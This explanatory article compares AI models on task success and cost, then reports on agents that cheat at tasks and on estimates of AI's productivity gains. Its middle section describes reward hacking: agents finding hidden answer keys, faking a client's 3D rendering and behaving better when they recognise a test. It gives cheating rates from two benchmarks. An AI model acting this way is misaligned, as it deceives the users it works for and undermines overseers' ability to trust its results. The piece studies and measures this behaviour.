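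The best models now complete about a fifth of a set of freelance projects acceptably, up from 2.5% a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a harder, internal version of GDPval and used 22% fewer output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A model's usefulness to a customer also depends on its cost. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index for strategy and operations, but it cost $3.48 per task, compared with $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5 is the better buy only if those 12 points are worth more than $3.45 per task to the customer.

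### Agents that cheat at the task

An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools) can appear to succeed without doing what the user wanted. It might find a hidden answer key, or use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering a client ordered. Researchers call this reward hacking. Like over-optimisation against a reward model, it often comes from training on a flawed reward.

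The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of this kind of behaviour in December 2026. The table gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, across 25 scenarios, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
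| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All five are capable recent models, so ability alone can't explain an almost eightyfold range. Developers' choices about rewards and post-training seem the likelier cause, though the scores don't prove it. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's models of a year earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether loss is related to the ranking without losses for all five models on the same text.

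Even a low rate of dishonest actions can be a nuisance. Gray Swan aims for a rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. With 20 independent chances a day, a rate of 0.8% means a 15% chance of at least one dishonest action, and a rate of 4.1% means a 57% chance. Real work may tempt an agent less than a scenario built to tempt it, but agents that recognise a test may behave better in it than they do at work, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment.

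Results were worse on another benchmark, CheatBench. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, put the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The two benchmarks use different tasks and partly different models, so neither is a reliable guide to how often a model would cheat in an office. On both, Claude Opus 5.5 was among the most honest models and Grok among the least.

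In IT Brew, Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, recommends instructions such as "Do your own work". These sometimes help but don't guarantee that a model won't cheat. MIRI lists results from a test in which a model cheated 80% of the time. Asking it not to "reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, and asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%. When it was asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%.

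### Estimates for the whole economy

Merali also estimated what better models could add to American productivity over a decade, using a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Merali multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by the average saving on those tasks and by labour's share of their cost. Acemoglu also multiplies by the proportion of those tasks that would be profitable to automate within the decade.

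| | Tasks affected | Gain per task | Labour's share | Profitable to automate | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 19.9% | 27% | 57% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Merali, 2024 | 19.9% | 61% | 57% | 100% | 6.9% |
| Merali, 2025 | 19.9% | 175% | 57% | 100% | 19.9% |

The 175% figure comes from extending the 8% annual time saving for five years. It is an increase in output per hour, whereas Acemoglu's calculation uses the share of labour cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. With a 175% increase, a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, which saves 64% of the labour cost of each task. Using 64% lowers Merali's later estimate from about 20% to about 7%. The lower estimate doesn't account for the possibility that the trend won't last or that some affected tasks aren't worth automating.

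Evidence from businesses in early 2026 was mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and thought AI had contributed. But in a February 2026 survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

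These numbers can't isolate the effect of pretraining loss. National statistics record only output and hours worked. Productivity can rise at constant loss because more people use AI, post-training improves or prices fall, or for reasons unrelated to AI. It can also stay flat while loss falls, if companies are slow to reorganise their work. To isolate the effect of loss, researchers would have to train base models that differ in loss, give them the same post-training, tools and price, and assign them to workers at random. Merali assigned models at random, but they were commercial models that differed in most of these respects.
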